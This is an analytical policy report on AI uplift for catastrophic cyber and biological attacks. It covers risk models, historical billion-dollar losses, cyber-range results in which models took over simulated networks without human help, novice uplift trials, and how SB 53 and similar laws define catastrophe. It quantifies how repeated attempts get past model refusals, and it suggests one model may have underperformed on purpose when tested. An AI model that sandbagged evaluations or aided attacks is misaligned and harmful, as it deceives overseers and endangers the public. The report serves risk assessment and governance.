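The nine models showed no consistent pattern by level of attacker. Amateur fraud rose the most, but the increases in the other scenarios did not follow the attacker's level. The design could hardly have revealed such a pattern, because the target and the form of attack change along with the attacker, and OC1 and OC5 have only one scenario each. A clearer test would compare attackers of different levels against the same target, such as an amateur and a state attacking the same utility, but the study had dropped the amateur case.

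Two pairs of scenarios do hold the attacker fixed and change the size of the target, to see whether AI helps attackers go after larger victims. It did not seem to for ransomware. More gangs attacked small companies and succeeded, but the numbers for large companies hardly changed. The results for power utilities were mixed, with the number of attackers rising more for large utilities but the number of successful attacks rising more for small ones. Because each pair keeps the same kind of attacker, a gang or a state, neither can show whether a weaker attacker could take on the targets that now need a state.

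The reliance on simulated experts probably matters more than any of these comparisons. In the one scenario that both people and Claude estimated, their probabilities differed by only 6% on average, but Claude's estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. The people's estimates of the total increase in risk were much larger, in places more than ten times Claude's. Claude also sometimes gave a lower risk for an AI that could do harder tasks, although it had been told that this AI could do all the easier ones too. Nobody knows whose estimates are better, because no data connect scores on these tests to criminals' success. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

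Better estimates of expected damage still would not give the probability of a billion-dollar attack. A thousand $100,000 attacks a year and a 1% yearly chance of one $10 billion attack both have an expected damage of $100 million a year, but only the second can produce a billion-dollar attack. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that rare, very costly attacks probably account for much of the expected damage, that experts find these hard to estimate, and that decision-makers might prefer the probability that damage exceeds a given amount.

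### Attacks that cost more than $1 billion

Past attacks are a better test of whether only states reach the threshold.

| Event | Attacker | Estimated loss | Where the loss fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| ILOVEYOU worm, 2000 | One former computing student | About $5 billion to $15 billion | Millions of computers |
| NotPetya, 2017 | State program (Russia) | About $10 billion | Companies in many countries |
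| Change Healthcare, 2024 | Organized group | About $3.1 billion | One company |
| Jaguar Land Rover, 2025 | Probably an organized group | £1.9 billion (about $2.5 billion) | One carmaker and some 5,000 other businesses |
| Binance, 2026 | State program (North Korea, according to the FBI) | About $6.3 billion | One company |

The sums that ransomware gangs demand in the SaferAI scenarios are a poor guide to how much harm the gangs can do. The clearest example is the attack by one such gang on Change Healthcare, which processes medical payments in the United States. Its owner, UnitedHealth, paid a ransom of $22 million, and the total cost it reported in its results was about 140 times that amount.

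The evidence on Jaguar Land Rover is weaker. The £1.9 billion figure is a modeled estimate by the Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British nonprofit, and includes losses at suppliers and dealers during a shutdown of about five weeks. A loose network of hackers calling itself Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters claimed responsibility, but hackers have reasons to make false claims. If the claim is true, a non-state group crossed the threshold by attacking a company with revenue of about £29 billion, far more than any company in the study's ransomware scenarios.

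States caused two of the five losses. The US and British governments blamed Russia's military for NotPetya, which hit Ukraine first and then spread to companies around the world. The $10 billion figure comes from a White House assessment that Wired reported in 2018. The FBI blamed North Korea for the other loss, a single theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in late October 2026 (The Record, *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*, 2026).

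ILOVEYOU is the only case with a lone attacker. Onel de Guzman, who wrote the worm in Manila, told the BBC in 2020 that he had wanted other people's passwords so he could go online for free, and had not expected the worm to reach the United States and Europe. He had some training in computing, so he was at most a skilled individual. The damage estimates are rough and consist largely of staff time and lost work. If the worm reached 50 million computers, according to some accounts, $10 billion in damage averages $200 per computer.

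Whether an individual has ever caused a billion-dollar cyber loss therefore depends on whether many small losses from one program count as one event. The same question arises when many separate attackers each cause a small loss. Suppose AI raised each of the nine uncertain steps in the smaller ransomware scenario to a 90% chance of success. The chance of completing all nine would rise from 6.4% to 39%, and the ten groups would carry out about 775 successful attacks a year instead of 128. At $1.3 million each, the total would pass $1 billion, but none of the attacks would count under a law that considers each incident separately. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from an association of AI developers, does not settle how to define uplift spread across many novices versus uplift that helps one attacker do something very large.

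ILOVEYOU and NotPetya also spread by themselves, so the damage, like that of a contagious disease, did not depend on the size of the attacker's operation. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that developers study NotPetya and the Morris worm, which a graduate student released in 1988, as precedents for catastrophic attacks. None of SaferAI's nine scenarios centers on self-spreading software, so the study leaves out the kind of attack that has brought a lone attacker closest to the threshold.

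### A model that breaks in without help

Murray and colleagues left amateurs out of their models of attacks on infrastructure because amateurs generally lack the skill to carry them out. That was reasonable in 2025, but a year later an AI model can supply much of that skill.

The strongest evidence is in the UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The institute tests models on "cyber ranges", simulated networks that a model tries to take over. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a range that represents a small, weakly defended company. The institute then built harder ranges in consultation with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. The institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*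 (2026) adds that the network's design had gone through a security review.

Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, took over Zero Energy in every completed run without human help. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. Its median cost was $168. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50.

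The $1,000 budget of an OC1 operation covers five runs at the median cost. An amateur could therefore afford an attack that required real expertise a year earlier, if conditions outside the test matched those in it.

In the Zero Energy test, the institute had switched off the models' safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The missing security team may matter most. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for hacking ability, found that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on both simulated network attacks and finding and exploiting software flaws, up from 94% and 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The score for evading detection barely rose, from 51% to 52%, and Zero Energy did not test this skill because there was nobody to evade. Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened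 targets.

Zero Energy is also a company network, but sabotaging a utility requires reaching the systems that control physical equipment. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a later version of Claude Mythos Preview completed Cooling Tower, the institute's simulation of an industrial control system, in 3 of 10 tries. No earlier model had completed it.

This shows that an assessor can no longer rule out an amateur blacking out a region just because amateurs lack skill, though none of it shows that an amateur could do so. The scenario now belongs on the list, with its own estimate of how many successful attacks to expect in a year.

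Irregular's *Threat Models* (2024) had already sorted attackers by what a better model would let them do next. A technically minded non-expert would be able to run an attack from start to finish, and a criminal organization would be able to attack hardened targets. The December results suggest that non-experts with unrestricted access to the model are close to being able to run a complete attack, at least against unmonitored networks. Irregular's own test suggests that GPT-6 Astra would not reliably enable criminal organizations to attack hardened targets.

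OpenAI defines its "Critical" level of cyber risk partly by whether a model can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, given only a general goal. With such a model, the attacker's own hacking skill would hardly matter. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had reached this level.

### What still separates attackers

An attacker who has an AI model do the hacking still needs access to its dangerous abilities. Murray and colleagues assumed that every attacker has full access, either by getting around the safeguards or by using a modified open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. They suggest that a later version of their formula could include the chance of getting this access.

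That chance is now harder to guess. OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra for all paying ChatGPT users, with safeguards on. OpenAI reports that in its tests of attempts to trick the model into disallowed cyber assistance, the model refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If attempts were independent, someone who made ten would have a 59% chance of getting at least one answer. But a single answer is far from a whole attack, and OpenAI restricts and monitors accounts that it considers risky. People who are good at getting around safeguards will do better than average, so skill matters again, though this skill is different from hacking. An open-weight model as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra would remove most of that obstacle.

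A larger budget matters mainly because it buys more attempts. An OC3 group's $1 million would pay for about 6,000 runs like those on Zero Energy, compared with the amateur's five. Suppose one in a thousand runs against well-defended companies succeeds. The group can try 6,000 companies and expect about six successes, while the amateur will almost certainly get none. Runs against well-defended companies would probably cost more than those on Zero Energy, which would widen the gap.

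SaferAI's human experts pointed to other barriers that technical help does not remove. To join LockBit, a criminal had to deposit one bitcoin, and a gang needs a reputation before victims take its threats seriously. The simulated experts added that more attacks mean more chances of getting caught. The deposit and the need for a reputation only hinder attackers who want to make money, so they should not reassure an assessor who is worried about sabotage.

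Intent therefore matters more as skill becomes easier to acquire. The states in the utility scenarios want the ability to cause a blackout during a future crisis, and they limit the damage to avoid full-scale retaliation. An individual who expects to stay anonymous has less reason to hold back. Probably few people want to black out a region, but nobody has a good estimate of how many, and a lack of skill no longer reliably stops those who do.

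Patience is harder for a model to replace. According to Futurism's account of Binance's investigation, the thieves prepared for months and held sham job interviews. The saboteurs in the utility scenarios must enter a network long before they act and stay unnoticed until a crisis. A five-hour run on a network without defenders is no evidence that a model could sustain either effort for an amateur.

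## Trials that give novices an AI model

Tests like those on the cyber ranges measure what a model can do on its own. To find out what a person could do with its help, researchers run an uplift trial. They recruit volunteers, randomly give some a model and the rest only the internet, and set everyone the same task, a harmless stand-in for part of an attack. If 30% of the people with the model succeed and 20% of the others do, the uplift is 10 percentage points. Assignment is random because people who choose to use AI might also be more capable or determined.

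The volunteers stand in for an attacker, so the choice of volunteers determines which kind of attacker the result applies to. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, a study led by RAND, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers with experience of such randomized controlled trials (RCTs). Researchers cannot recruit real attackers, so they use students or professionals, whose motives and constraints differ from an attacker's. The largest recent trials mostly recruited novices.

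### Written tasks

Novices do much better on written tasks when they have an AI model. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a study in which non-experts wrote instructions for a laboratory procedure with viruses. Those with a model had 4.7 times the odds of producing feasible instructions (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). The institute does not give the number of participants or either group's success rate, so the size of the effect is hard to judge. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so 4.7 times the odds could mean a rise in the success rate from 5% to about 20%, or from 50% to about 82%.

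*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without them (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The trial was run by the AI company Scale AI, the biosecurity organization SecureBio and others. Its widely quoted figure needs the same caution, because it is also a ratio of odds. Accuracy itself rose from about 5% to just over 17%, or roughly three and a half times.

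The 57 participants worked on eight sets of biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those given access to AI could combine several models from 2025. The models helped on every set except a long virology task, on which people with models scored 0.53 and people without them scored 0.58. Everyone doing that task had received the key research paper, which may have removed the part where a model helps most. The researchers had also accidentally left out part of the instructions.

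Novices with models beat experts on three of the four question sets that allowed a comparison. However, the experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so the result does not show that the novices were as capable. Models often did better alone than with a novice. On a set of molecular biology questions, the best model scored 0.49 alone and novices with models scored 0.25. Many novices would have done better by copying the best model's answers. A written trial therefore partly measures knowledge that participants can submit without understanding it.

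Trials of newer models can be too small to reveal much. Beam's developer acknowledges in *Beam Model Technical Report* that its trial had a small sample and a significant outlier. If a trial gave a model to ten people and all failed, for example, the true success rate could still be as high as 26%.

### Laboratory tasks

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested novices in a laboratory, where copying an answer is not enough. They gave 153 participants, most of them undergraduates, five tasks that resemble parts of the work of producing a virus. Participants worked alone in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Seventy-seven could use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without some of the usual safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet.

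The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks. Four people with models succeeded (5.2%), compared with five without (6.6%). This is no evidence of uplift and only weak evidence against it, because the 95% interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The models might have cut the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

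Other measures suggest a modest benefit. At 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked, the completion rate was higher among people with models. In a task that involved keeping cells alive, 69% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55% of those without, and they finished about six days sooner. Pooling all five tasks, the researchers estimated that models multiply the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the main results were too sparse, so it deserves less weight than the measures they chose in advance.

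Other laboratory evidence is more limited. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory with at most ten participants. The UK AI Security Institute reports that novices in its internal studies could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model, and that those who used it more were more likely to succeed. But it gives no success rate for people without a model, and the heavy users may have been more persistent. In the larger trial, Hong and colleagues found no clear link between how much participants used the models and whether they succeeded in the cell task.

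### Why the results differ

Novices often cannot tell when a model is wrong. In one of the laboratory tasks, the models frequently recommended the wrong materials, an error an expert might have noticed. Participants with models placed their first orders sooner than those without, but were no more likely to order the right ones.

Some skills are also easier to learn by watching. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. This supports the weaker version of the tacit knowledge argument, that the skills take practice. The cell task is evidence against it, because more than half the people without a model succeeded at a task that was supposed to depend heavily on tacit knowledge.

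Part of the difference is statistical. A modest benefit would be easier to detect in the written trial, which could count many separate answers, than in the laboratory trial, whose main measure was a single rare outcome that required success at three tasks. Chan and colleagues advise against directly comparing uplift estimates from different kinds of trials.

An assessor can conclude from the written trials that finding and organizing information is now a smaller obstacle for novices. CSIS points out that the UK result concerned writing a protocol, not producing anything. In the laboratory trial, mid-2025 models did not make most novices competent within eight weeks. Five people finished the core tasks without AI, so the baseline is not zero, but they had an equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, and they did separate tasks instead of one continuous project. None of these trials covered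 obtaining a dangerous agent, making enough of it or releasing it, so they cannot establish whether a novice could reach a casualty threshold.

### A trial with a casualty threshold

Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, made the threshold part of the task. Their trial, run by Amazon with outside specialists, asked 527 people with little training to plan chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. The chemical, biological and radiological plans had to aim for at least 100 casualties, and the participants writing them played a lone extremist with $7,500. The nuclear group played a smuggler with $75,000. Some participants had an unreleased model from the start, some had only the internet, and others first planned without the model and then used it to revise their plans. The specialists who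 rated the plans did not know which ones the model had helped with.

Under the trial's rules, only the radiological plans showed "material uplift". For plans made with the model, the lowest of the specialists' average estimates of the chance of mass casualties was 21% for radiological attacks, 11% for chemical ones and 2.6% for biological ones. These estimates bear more directly on the chance of crossing a catastrophic threshold than a laboratory task score does, but they are guesses about plans that nobody carried out. The chemical estimate seems high for an amateur with $7,500. Aum Shinrikyo, which had its own chemists and a fortune, reached 100 casualties in an attack at most twice, depending on who counts as injured.

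The trial also defined material uplift in a way that was poorly suited to detecting changes in the chance of a rare catastrophe. The difference had to be statistically significant and at least 10% of the scale, for both new and revised plans. On a scale from 0 to 100%, a fiftyfold rise in the chance of mass casualties, from 0.1% to 5%, would not count. On the measure that gave biological plans 2.6%, the model could not have met the standard even if plans made without it had scored zero. Other measures, such as technical accuracy, could still have shown material uplift.

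### Groups, and attackers with more time

A novice's failure reveals little about what an organized group could do. Suppose a project has three tasks, and one person has a 30% chance of completing each. Working alone, that person has a 2.7% chance of completing all three. A group of five such people, needing only one success at each task, has about a 58% chance if their attempts are independent. Real attempts are not independent, because group members share mistakes and bad leaders, as Aum's did. Still, a group can divide the work or recruit someone who has the skills, whereas the laboratory trial prohibited participants from getting outside help.

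Trials with teams are rare. Gupta and colleagues describe one by RAND in which 15 teams planned biological attacks, some with a model and some without. The trial found no significant difference between the two groups, but the models dated from the summer of 2023, so the result is now mainly of historical interest.

Short trials are also a poor guide to what an attacker could do in a year. Eight weeks is long for a trial, but the sessions added up to only 156 hours, compared with about 2,000 in a full-time year, and participants were not supposed to study the tasks at home. Someone who had reached a late stage when the trial ended might have finished with more time or stayed stuck. One researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues expected that a person new to AI would show little uplift at first but might succeed after six months of learning to use it.

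Models also improve while a trial is being run and published. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a RAND trial in which 157 people attempted three simulated cyberattacks with or without models from 2025. Almost nobody completed the harder two. For *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) then gave the same challenges to AI agents available in April 2026. The agents solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, while the human participants had been given eight hours. The researchers used simple prompts that required no real knowledge of hacking. They did not repeat the trial with novices, but the finding that these attacks were too hard for novices was probably out of date when RAND published it in May.

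The laboratory result may hold for longer, because a software agent can take over a person's work at a computer more easily than at a laboratory bench. But that difference may shrink, since Chan and colleagues describe experiments in which AI-written scripts controlled a laboratory robot.

### Small relative gains, large absolute gains

The RAND cyber trial is unusual because it compared novices with more technical participants. On the easiest attack, the model raised novices' completion rate by 18 percentage points and technical participants' by 5. Among participants who finished a challenge, novices were 2.2 times as fast with AI and technical participants were 1.4 times as fast. Most of these results were not statistically significant, but they fit the idea that AI helps most with skills a person lacks. AI helped novices most at the beginning of an attack, possibly by teaching them the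 basics or keeping them from giving up.

On a harder task, experts can gain more from a model than novices do. In 2024 OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 50 biology PhDs and 50 students. Access to the model raised the PhDs' accuracy scores by 0.88 points out of ten and the students' by 0.25, though neither gain was statistically significant. If a task is too hard for novices even with help, a model can improve only the results of people who are already close to succeeding.

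An example with invented numbers shows why it matters how researchers report uplift.

| | Novice | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success without the model | 0.1% | 20% |
| Chance of success with the model | 0.4% | 30% |
| Relative uplift | 4 times | 1.5 times |
| Absolute uplift | 0.3 points | 10 points |
| Extra successes per 1,000 attempts | 3 | 100 |

The model quadruples the novice's chance of success and raises the expert's by only half, but the expert's absolute gain is 33 times as large. Novices would account for more of the extra successes only if they made more than 33 times as many attempts. Suppose, as in the first invented table, that novices make 200 attempts a year and experts 20, and that 1% of novices' successes and 5% of experts' cross the catastrophic threshold. The model then adds 0.006 catastrophes a year from novices and 0.1 from experts. A developer that reported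 only the relative figures would draw attention to novices, even though experts account for most of the added catastrophes.

Trials with experts are therefore especially useful, but their results are hard to compare. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) calls Anthropic's expert trials highly relevant to biological risk but notes that they have no standard design. Measured uplift has not risen steadily across Claude models, and it dipped with Claude Opus 4.6. The model may have been less helpful, or it may have recognized that it was being tested and performed below its ability.

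### Specifying the attacker before the trial

Even "novice" describes different people in different trials.

| Trial | Who took part as a novice | Time | Resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written biology problems | People with little or no experience of complex biological experiments, including some with scientific training | Up to 13 hours for the longest tasks | A computer |
| Laboratory tasks | People with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques | 156 hours over eight weeks | Equipped laboratory and materials |
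| Plans for biological attacks | People with at least one relevant college course but no degree in the field | One or two planning stages | An imagined $7,500 |

Participants in the laboratory trial had far better facilities than the lone extremist in the planning trial could afford, so neither trial's results apply to the attacker assumed in the other.

Paskov and colleagues argue that researchers should state which path to harm a task covers and how their participants differ from the attackers of interest. Failure on one path does not rule out the others. Some of their interviewees suggested asking specialists before a trial how well the task represents the real problem, and recording in advance what each result would imply. They also recommended giving participants similar training in AI and keeping the model version fixed.

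A developer can use Zhang's six attributes, from prior knowledge to money and time, to write down the attacker it assumes. Zhang compares this to a medical trial's analysis plan, which researchers register before they see the data. Writing the description beforehand would stop a developer from testing students for a day and later presenting the result as evidence about "well-resourced attackers".

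### Why state programs are out of reach

CSIS recommends tests that compare what novices, experts, organizations and states can do with and without a model. A full trial is practically impossible for states. Replacing each of the 153 participants in the laboratory trial with an OC4 team of 100 would require 15,300 people. Real state programs are few and secret, and researchers could not randomly choose which ones get a model.

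Researchers can test parts of such a program's work, for example by giving specialists at a national laboratory difficult design problems with or without a model. That could show whether the model helps an expert, but not whether it would help hundreds of experts coordinate or obtain materials. Success rates may also understate the benefit. If specialists already solve 95% of the problems without a model, it can raise that rate by at most five percentage points, even if it cuts the work from a month to a day.

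Chan and colleagues expect AI to help states less in relative terms, because states can already do so much, but argue that even modest improvements could matter more in absolute terms. The invented example shows how both can be true. For real state programs, an assessor has to use intelligence, history and tests of individual specialists to estimate the gain.

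## The attackers implied by laws and official codes

Legislators in the United States have mostly avoided choosing an attacker, which researchers who run a trial cannot do because they have to recruit somebody. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 29, 2025, defines a catastrophe by its size and by what the model does, without specifying an attacker.

The definition of "catastrophic risk", as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws, has two parts, and a scenario must satisfy both. The first is the size of the harm: a single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause property losses above $1 billion. The second is the model's conduct. It must do one of three things:

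- help someone make or release a nuclear, radiological, biological or chemical weapon, if the help amounts to "expert-level assistance"
- commit a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision"
- evade the control of its developer or user.

Even specialists can fail to separate the two parts. *California's SB 53*, an explainer from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, lists the casualty threshold and the three kinds of conduct as four alternatives. On that reading, expert-level help with a weapon would count as catastrophic even if the weapon could hurt only one person.

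New York and Illinois have since adopted almost the same definition as California. New York's is in the amended version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which the governor signed on March 27, 2026, after signing a first version in December 2025, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a law firm's summary. Illinois's is in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which became law on July 6, 2026, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reports.

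Two earlier American texts did mention a kind of person. SB 1047, a California bill that Newsom vetoed in September 2024, referred to an "ordinary person", and the Biden administration's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) referred to "non-experts". The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI and NIST's draft guidance on misuse (AI 800-1) both expect developers to think about attackers, but leave developers to supply much of the description.

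| Text | Status in December 2026 | Size of harm | Words about the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (US) | Revoked January 20, 2025 | "Serious risk"; no figure | "Non-experts" for weapons, nobody for cyberattacks |
| SB 1047 (California) | Vetoed | Mass casualties or $500 million | "Ordinary person", in an exclusion |
| SB 53 (California) | In force | More than 50 people or $1 billion | None |
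| RAISE Act (New York) | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Same as SB 53 | None |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Takes effect January 1, 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 | Same as SB 53 | None |
| EU code, safety and security chapter | Voluntary, published July 2025 | No figure | Malicious actors of any level |
| NIST AI 800-1 | Voluntary draft | No figure | Whoever the developer describes |

### Who receives "expert-level assistance"

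SB 53 does not define "expert-level assistance". The model in the opening example explains failed virus work as well as a specialist does. Its two possible users are the man working alone at home and the sect with two microbiologists.

If the phrase means help that makes a novice perform like an expert, the man at home is the relevant attacker, and a developer would need a trial with novices. In the best laboratory trial so far, novices with models completed the core tasks no more often than those without. The developer could therefore conclude that its model does not provide expert-level assistance, even though it answers questions as well as a specialist. Help for the sect would probably not count, because its microbiologists are already experts. Aum Shinrikyo's virologist would be a borderline case, since he was an expert in the wrong field.

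The phrase could instead mean help that is useful to an expert, as an "expert-level" course is a course for experts. The relevant attacker is then the sect, and the developer should test its model with specialists. A model that corrected the microbiologists' mistakes would qualify even if the man at home could not understand the corrections. But this reading excludes a model that guides beginners through work that specialists find routine. That would be a strange gap in a law about catastrophic weapons, because such a model could greatly increase the number of people able to attempt an attack.

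Neither reading fits the words very well, because "expert-level" describes the assistance and nothing in the clause describes the person who receives it. The most natural meaning is help as good as an expert would give, whoever gets it. California's legislators could have copied "non-experts" from the executive order or "ordinary person" from their own earlier bill, but used neither in this clause. The omission is weak evidence of intent, though it makes it harder to argue that the clause protects only against novices.

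On this third reading, a developer can determine whether a model gives expert-level assistance by comparing its answers with those of specialists, without recruiting anyone to play the attacker. The attacker still matters for the rest of the definition, because the developer must also judge whether the assistance could lead to more than 50 casualties. If the man at home has no realistic chance of using expert-level assistance, a model can give it to him without creating a catastrophic risk.

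### Information that is already public

SB 53 excludes risks from information that the public can already get "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model, the kind of broadly trained AI model the law regulates. This exclusion sets part of the baseline, and how much it covers depends on the attacker.

Suppose a technical paper contains the answer to the man's question and the model explains it in plain language. A microbiologist may learn nothing from the explanation that the paper didn't already provide. The man could download the paper but not understand it, so the explanation gives him something new. The law does not specify whose understanding determines whether two forms are "substantially similar". If the standard is an expert's, the exclusion covers most explanations of published science, which are the help that novices lack.

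SB 1047 was clearer about the person, but its exclusion for public information left a loophole. *Guide to SB 1047*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the exclusion, which applied to information "reasonably publicly accessible by an ordinary person" from sources other than a model the bill covered. Another post, *My takes on SB 1047*, points out that these sources included smaller models outside the bill, which already put nearly all published information within ordinary people's reach. A developer might then have been responsible only if its covered model had done original intellectual work. That probably overstates the problem, since a smaller model's explanation could be wrong or incomplete, but the loophole would have widened as smaller models improved.

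SB 53 closes that loophole by disregarding what other foundation models can provide. A developer covered by the law could not use this exclusion by arguing that an existing model such as Kimi K3 already gives novices the same help, as Beam's developer argued in its trial. It could still argue that, because this help is already available, its own model does not "materially contribute" to the harm. How much contribution is material is legally unsettled.

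### Cyberattacks that a person directs

SB 53 covers a cyberattack only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision, a condition missing from its weapons clause. If an attacker chooses each step and uses the model as an assistant, the attack may fall outside the law, regardless of the damage or the attacker's skill.

An earlier draft had no such gap. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a July 16 hearing, describes a bill that covered models able to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack". By September, legislators had removed "assist" and added the condition about human oversight. In a second analysis, the committee listed the changes to the bill and attributed them to opponents' concerns. It mentioned "narrowing and refining various definitions" but did not explain this change.

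Legislators made two other changes to the threshold between July and September. They lowered the number of casualties from more than 100 to more than 50. The Tokyo subway attack would meet the enacted threshold but not the July one if only the dead and the severely poisoned, about 66 people, are counted. Legislators also removed the words "scheme, or course of conduct", so only harm from a "single incident" counts. In the earlier ransomware example, ten gangs together did about $1 billion in damage a year through hundreds of separate attacks. Under the July wording, an assessor could have added up one gang's attacks, though the total would still have been only about $100 million a year. The enacted wording probably requires the assessor to count each attack separately.

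Under the condition about oversight, the law probably covers an amateur who gives GPT-6.2 Astra a target and leaves it to carry out the attack by itself, but probably not a professional who approves every step. Any of the four types of attacker could work either way, though some are more likely than others to supervise the model. The states in SaferAI's scenarios want to black out a region without provoking full-scale retaliation, so they have good reason to keep people in charge. The clause would also not have covered the gang behind the Change Healthcare attack if its members had used a model only as an assistant.

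The attacker's skill may matter indirectly, by affecting whether supervision counts as "meaningful". An expert who watches the model work and clicks "approve" at every step would be supervising it meaningfully, but a court could decide that an amateur who does the same without understanding any of the steps is not. The law would then cover the amateur's attack.

A court might also try to avoid the problem by reading "oversight" as control by someone who would prevent the harm. That would be sensible policy, but "human intervention" describes an attacker's instructions just as well as those of someone trying to prevent harm. The clause about evading control doesn't clearly help either. When a user tricks a model into ignoring its safeguards, the user has defeated the developer's controls, and it is a stretch to say the model evaded them.

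A developer that assessed only the cyber risks in SB 53's definition could therefore leave out most attacks by states and organized groups, even though these attackers have caused most of the known billion-dollar losses. The clause makes more sense as protection against models that act on their own than as a rule about misuse.

### Whose attack is "foreseeable and material"

SB 53 applies to a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work will materially contribute to a catastrophe. It does not define "foreseeable" or "material", so an assessor has to decide which attackers to consider.

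An assessor could assume the most likely attacker. In ordinary negligence law, foreseeability concerns what a reasonable person would anticipate, and a reasonable developer would start with the kinds of people who have attempted such attacks before. But "most likely" can mean most likely to try or most likely to cause a catastrophe. In the table of invented yearly rates, novices make most of the attempts, but organized groups and state programs cause most of the catastrophes. An assessor who assumes the attacker most likely to try will therefore almost always find a negligible risk. The second meaning suits a law about catastrophes better.

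New York's original bill would have given more support for assuming the most likely attacker. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, it required harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities and the developer's conduct to be a "substantial factor". The 2026 amendment replaced that wording with California's, which can cover risks that are not probable.

An assessor could also assume the most capable plausible attacker. Rare events can be foreseeable, and a legislature that sets a threshold at 50 casualties presumably cares about them. SB 53 also covers the "storage" of a model and requires large developers to describe how they protect unreleased weights from "internal or external parties". Both provisions give developers reason to consider capable thieves, including states. But the most capable attacker is a poor choice for judging what the model adds, because a state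 program that would have succeeded anyway gains little. A developer that considered only states might find no material contribution and never examine the novices its model helps most. Nuclear plants avoid this problem because their regulations specify the attacker and the plant does not make anyone more capable.

The best reading is that the assessor should consider all plausible attackers. The law concerns the risk created by a developer's model, and a public release reaches novices, experts, groups and states at the same time. The definition does not limit the risk to any one of them.

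Whether a developer judges attackers separately or together can change its conclusion, even when everyone agrees about the numbers. Suppose a model adds 0.4 percentage points to the yearly chance of a catastrophe from each of the four types of attacker, and the developer treats any increase below one point as immaterial. If the developer judges each type separately, it will dismiss all four increases, but together they add about 1.6 points, which is over its limit.

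It is difficult to consider every attacker because nobody has reliable numbers for four types of attacker. But the law doesn't require numbers, and it doesn't define "material" with a figure. A developer can still list the attackers it considered, explain which contribute most to the risk, and give reasons for excluding the rest.

### Texts that mention the attacker

A law's test for causation can depend on what the attacker could already do. *SB 1047* would have prohibited a developer from releasing a model with an unreasonable risk that it would "cause or materially enable a critical harm". *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* explains that judges would often ask whether the malicious actor could have caused the harm anyway. This question distinguishes that particular attacker's baseline from the uplift the model provides.

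That test would have favored claims about weaker attackers. In the earlier invented example, a model raises a state program's chance of success from 70% to 90%. Out of every 90 attacks that succeed with the model, about 70 would have succeeded without it, so a judge would usually find that the state could have succeeded alone. The same model raises a novice's chance from 0.1% to 2%, so 19 out of 20 novices who succeed with it would have failed without it. It is unsettled whether SB 53's phrase "materially contribute" requires the same comparison.

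SB 1047 was broader than SB 53 on cyberattacks that people direct. The summary's definition of critical harm includes at least $500 million in damage caused by a model giving "precise instructions" for an attack, or a series of attacks, on critical infrastructure. This would have covered damage by either a gang or a state that followed the instructions. It would have excluded many attacks on ordinary companies because they aren't critical infrastructure.

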